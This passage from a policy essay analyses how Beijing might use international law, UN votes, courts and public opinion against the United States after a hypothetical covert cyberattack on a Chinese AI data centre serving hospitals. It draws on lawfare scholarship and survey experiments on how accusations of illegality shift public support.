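The closest precedent is the sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines between Russia and Germany in September 2022, for which no government took responsibility. In March 2023 Russia asked the UN Security Council to set up an international inquiry. Only Russia, China and Brazil voted in favour and the other 12 members abstained, so the proposal failed without a veto. Several of the abstaining members wanted to wait for the Danish, German and Swedish investigations.

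China could fairly say that it supported an inquiry then and wants one now. Parties to a dispute must abstain from Security Council votes on its peaceful settlement, so Beijing could argue that Washington had no right to veto an inquiry. Washington would answer that it was not a party, and Council members have rarely enforced the rule. The larger problem for Beijing is that independent investigators would ask to inspect the data centre.

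In Smith's second stage, Beijing tries to delay or deter third parties. He asks whether, in a war over Taiwan, Malaysia would open its straits to American ships, Singapore would let them resupply, the Philippines would grant bases and overflight, and Japan would agree to combat missions from its territory. Many US partners read the law on the use of force more narrowly than Washington does, and Smith thinks a delay of hours or days could affect the fighting.

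A cyberattack needs none of these permissions, so Beijing's arguments could not have delayed it. The arguments would matter afterwards, if Washington feared retaliation and wanted to send more aircraft to the region. Governments asked to host the aircraft would want to know whether the United States had started the crisis, and a US refusal to comment would not reassure them.

### Hospitals and banks in the same building

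Foreign audiences would probably hear more about the hospitals than about sovereignty. In an armed conflict, an attacker may strike only military objectives, which are things that contribute effectively to military action through their nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction or capture brings a definite military advantage. A data centre that trains commercial models does not qualify. It might if the PLA used it to develop weapons, but the attacker would still have to call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military advantage. Medical services have additional protection. Beijing could therefore argue that the centre was civilian and that, even if part of it was not, the attack was still unlawful.

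Lawyers disagree about whether disabling a computer without damaging it is an "attack" under these rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross says it is, while some governments require injury or physical damage.

Beijing would also find it difficult to call the outage a war crime. These rules apply only in an armed conflict, so it would have to accept that one had begun, and China has urged caution about applying them to cyberspace. It could more easily say that the attack violated Chinese sovereignty and the UN's voluntary norm against damaging critical infrastructure, although breaking that norm is not in itself unlawful.

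Washington could reply that Beijing had put its own hospitals at risk. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which China has joined, requires governments to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible. But the defender's breach does not release the attacker from its own duties. Washington would also struggle to make this argument without admitting the attack, because it could not deny involvement and also explain why the harm was proportionate.

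Beijing would find it hard to prove that the attack had killed anyone. In June 2024 criminals launched a cyberattack on a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. A year later one hospital trust said a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. A careful Chinese investigation might take as long, and by then most foreign newspapers would have lost interest, so officials would be tempted to announce deaths before they could prove them.

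### The first months

In Smith's third stage, the PLA wears down an opponent's willingness to fight by publicising its crimes, real or invented. He gives an example from 2020, when the Chinese Foreign Ministry official Zhao Lijian posted a fake picture of a grinning Australian soldier holding a knife to an Afghan child's neck. Analysts judged that about half of the accounts spreading the post were probably fake. An Australian inquiry had just found evidence of real war crimes by the country's special forces. In 2023 Australia's top general said the United States had warned that the allegations might stop American troops from working with the unit. That warning followed from Australia's own investigation and had little to do with the Chinese picture. After an attack on the data centre, genuine hospital records would help Beijing more than anything it made up.

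The fourth stage is dividing coalitions. Smith points out that allies give American operations legitimacy as well as troops, and that they often disagree about the law. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Australian pilots under American command abandoned 40 bombing missions because they doubted that the targets were lawful or feared too many civilian deaths. Iraq had done nothing to cause that disagreement, but China could try to cause one by asking each American ally whether the attack was lawful. If the evidence pointed to Washington, Germany and France, which treat sovereignty as a binding rule online, would struggle to defend the attack, while Britain, which does not, would find it easier.

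Alliances might hold anyway. Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* reports an experiment in six countries, including China, in which people were more willing to send troops to stop an invasion if the victim was their country's ally. The effect was stronger in NATO countries than elsewhere. But in this case the ally would be the suspected attacker, not the victim. If Chinese retaliation killed Americans, the resulting unity would probably outweigh the division caused by Beijing's legal arguments.

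**The General Assembly.** No state has a veto in the General Assembly, and a majority of UN members can call an emergency session. In November 1981 the Assembly condemned Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor as aggression, a word the Security Council had not used. After an attack on the data centre, the Assembly could condemn it, call for compensation or ask for an inquiry, but could not compel anyone to act. Smith thinks such votes still carry weight and cites the February 2023 resolution calling on Russia to leave Ukraine. The resolution passed with 141 votes, but Russia did not withdraw its forces.

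China would need two-thirds of the governments voting in the General Assembly, and many would hesitate to accuse the United States on disputed evidence. Beijing could win more of them with a text that deplored attacks on civilian computing without naming anyone, although Washington might then vote for it too. Winning a two-thirds vote would be harder than blocking a debate, which China did in 2022 when it persuaded the UN Human Rights Council to reject, by 19 votes to 17, a debate on Xinjiang. Smith notes that some governments cited fear of alienating Beijing.

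Since January 2024 a Chinese law on state immunity has let people sue foreign governments in Chinese courts over deaths, injuries or property damage caused by conduct on Chinese territory. A bereaved family or a bank could try to use it, but the court would have to decide whether a hacker working abroad had acted in China. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a similar claim against Ethiopia, which was accused of infecting a man's computer in Maryland, because the alleged wrong had not taken place entirely in the United States. Chinese judges might be more favourable to the plaintiff. But embassies and military property remain immune, so a judgment against Washington would probably be as hard to collect as the one Missouri won against China in March 2025. That judgment was for about $24 billion over the Covid-19 pandemic, in a case that Beijing refused to defend.

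Chinese courts have more power over companies. If officials accused an American technology firm of helping the attackers, they could use the counter-sanctions laws against its assets in China, and from 2027 prosecutors might be able to sue it. The firm would have a strong reason to deny any part in the attack and to refuse to help with another.

**Courts in allied countries.** The lawsuits over American bases that Cheng fears could reach courts in Japan, Australia, Singapore and the Philippines. He thinks Beijing would combine them with promises of investment or threats to close factories. Higher courts have so far sided with their governments. In March 1959 a Tokyo court held that the American military presence violated Japan's pacifist constitution. Japan's Supreme Court overturned the ruling that December, saying that judges should not review such a political treaty unless it was clearly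 unconstitutional. In 2016 the Philippine Supreme Court upheld an agreement giving American forces access to bases.

The German case is the closest parallel to a cyberattack because it concerned a base that relays data. Yemeni plaintiffs argued that Germany had to do more to stop the United States from using its Ramstein air base for unlawful drone strikes. The Constitutional Court rejected their complaint in July 2025. But it accepted that Germany could have a duty to protect people abroad if there was a serious danger of systematic violations of international law and a sufficient connection to Germany. A single attack on a data centre would not be systematic, though a declared policy of disabling rival AI projects might come closer. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can make a government state its position in public. The Tokyo ruling also caused nine months of uncertainty before the higher court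 reversed it.

Cheng also suggests that courts in third countries might issue arrest warrants for American leaders. Such warrants would normally require a war crime or another grave international crime, and in 2002 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled that a serving foreign minister is immune from them abroad. Junior officers have less protection, but prosecutors would have to identify them first. Chinese police could name suspects much sooner, as they did after the Harbin games.

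### The years after

The General Assembly could also ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion. China rejects binding judgments but has taken part in advisory cases, including one on Kosovo in 2009. The court would not need to decide who attacked the data centre if the Assembly asked only whether a state may sabotage another's AI programme to prevent a future danger. Advisory opinions are not binding and usually take several months to two years.

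A favourable opinion can still have an effect. In 2019 the court advised Britain to give up the Chagos Islands. Britain disagreed, but in 2025 it signed a treaty to hand them to Mauritius.

The court's answer might not suit Beijing. When the Assembly asked about nuclear weapons, the court said in 1996 that using them would generally be unlawful, but that it could not decide whether this held in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. A government that had disabled a superintelligence project would say that its survival had been at stake, and it would benefit if the judges left the same gap for AI.

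In Smith's final stage, China quickly normalises its hold on territory it has seized. After an attack on the data centre, Beijing would instead have to stop other governments from accepting the sabotage as normal. It would need to keep protesting, because some lawyers read the silence after the strike on Syria's reactor as tolerance. But Beijing might not want the strictest possible rule against such attacks, because if Washington faced no consequences, China would have a precedent for disabling an American laboratory.

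### Whether accusations of illegality change minds

Smith's account assumes that people will withdraw support from a government they think has broken the law. Survey experiments support that to a degree. In September 2013 the American political scientists Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace gave about 2,000 US adults different arguments about drone strikes and compared their views with those of a group that had read none. Some read a defence of the strikes from America's top military officers. Others read criticism from the UN or Human Rights Watch that the strikes did not work, violated other countries' sovereignty or did too little to protect civilians.

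Kreps and Wallace (2016) found that legal criticisms reduced Americans' approval of drone strikes by 6 to 8 per cent (*International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes*; summarised in *International law and US public support for drone strikes*, OpenGlobalRights). The fall was modest, but they estimated that it would leave Americans much more evenly divided. Criticism of the strikes' effectiveness had about half as much effect as the legal criticisms, and the officers' defence changed little.

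Charles Dunlap, who popularised the term "lawfare", argued that a study by Kreps and Wallace relied on unrepresentative paid online volunteers and overstated civilian deaths in its wording. Kreps and Wallace replied in Just Security's *Public Opinion, International Law, and Drone Strikes* that adjusting for party loyalty gave similar results. They also said the public had found the government more credible than its critics, but the critics had changed more minds. A critic writing for OpenGlobalRights pointed out that they had not tested the effect of American casualties. That omission matters because Dill and Livia Schubiger, in a survey of about 3,000 Americans, found that preferences broadly matched the core rules of war unless American soldiers' lives were at risk. Remote sabotage puts no soldiers at risk, so Americans might judge it by stricter standards until China retaliated.

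An accusation from Beijing would probably be less persuasive than one from the UN. *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States* (Chaudoin and Lim, 2025) reports a survey of 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey about Russian war crimes in Ukraine. When the United States made the accusation, respondents on average became less likely to believe it, less willing to support sanctions and less trusting of the United States. The same accusation from the International Criminal Court persuaded some people, but its average effects were small and often not statistically significant.

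Chaudoin and Lim also cite earlier studies more directly relevant to China. One found that accusations from the wronged country have little effect because people expect that country to be biased. In another, Chinese messages praising China persuaded Indian respondents, while Chinese messages attacking the United States backfired. A third found that a General Assembly resolution against Russia's invasion of Ukraine lowered approval of Russia's leaders in countries where media coverage of the UN was one-sided, and had less effect elsewhere. These findings suggest that Beijing should seek a UN resolution and leave most of the accusing to others.

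The accused government can also defend itself. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) tested replies to accusations of aggression and human rights abuse on the American public and on foreign policy professionals around the world. Both denials and claims of special circumstances made people less willing to punish the accused government. When an international organisation contradicted the government, denials lost their effect, but claims of special circumstances kept some of theirs. Washington could therefore deny the attack until an international body blamed it, after which it would do better to say that the AI project had been an emergency.

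These experiments are limited because respondents read a few sentences and answer at once, while a real crisis lasts for weeks and includes competing reports. The questions can also affect the answers. According to Political Science Now's *Breaking Bad?*, asking Americans for their preferences about war crimes left them with a poorer understanding of what the law requires. A review in Just Security suggested that support for drone strikes may depend largely on what people hear about civilian casualties. If so, the hospitals would matter more to Beijing's case than any legal argument.

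Changing public opinion might still not change policy. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,282 American adults found that only one in four supported the strikes (Lange, *Just 1 in 4 Americans Supports US Strikes on Iran*), yet the bombing went on for more than a month. The poll did not measure whether people thought the war was lawful, but the episode shows how little public support a government may need to keep fighting. A government also needs no public support before launching a secret cyberattack.

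### How Western governments might prepare

Smith wants the United States to prepare only for defence. He proposes small teams of lawyers, intelligence analysts, media specialists and people who know the local language and culture. They would work in military commands and embassies, ready to answer Chinese legal claims before they spread. To predict those claims, the teams would work backwards from what the PLA needs in a war, consider where China's current arguments could lead, and watch Chinese exercises for signs that lawyers were taking part.

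He opposes legal attacks because they would weaken rules that help Washington attract allies, and would let Beijing dismiss genuine attempts to enforce the law as lawfare. He counts ordinary sanctions as lawful policy. He also tells commanders to avoid clever readings of the law that sound hypocritical abroad, and to weigh short-term gains against the harm to America's reputation.

Cheng argues that the United States can no longer treat legal warfare as purely defensive, though his proposals are milder than that sounds. He wants American military lawyers to study Chinese military law so they can identify and publicise Chinese violations, and he wants allies to settle their differences over targeting before a war. He mentions Israeli teams that record combat operations as they happen to rebut false charges, but warns that rebuttal leaves the initiative with the accuser. He also advises Washington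 to stay out of treaties an opponent could use against it, including UNCLOS.

Cheng and Smith differ over the value of committing to international law. Cheng sees treaties mainly as constraints that China will ignore and America will obey. Smith thinks the allied support America gains by consistently obeying the law may often outweigh the military advantage of defying it. China's conduct in the South China Sea, where it has ignored an arbitral award that binds it, supports Cheng's point about China. But America has also given Beijing an easy reply to American criticism by staying out of UNCLOS.

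Güzel combines the two approaches in *Countering Chinese lawfare in the Indo-Pacific*, a paper for a British think tank. He wants Britain to set up a central lawfare office, help Asian partners bring legal claims, and build a "legal arsenal" for use against China.

None of these measures would help much if the United States had carried out the attack and would not admit it. Smith's teams could answer false claims about deaths, but they could not defend an operation their government refused to discuss. Güzel's most useful proposal here is to test allied legal positions for weaknesses in advance. Washington could ask its allies now whether they would consider it lawful to disable a rival's data centre in peacetime.
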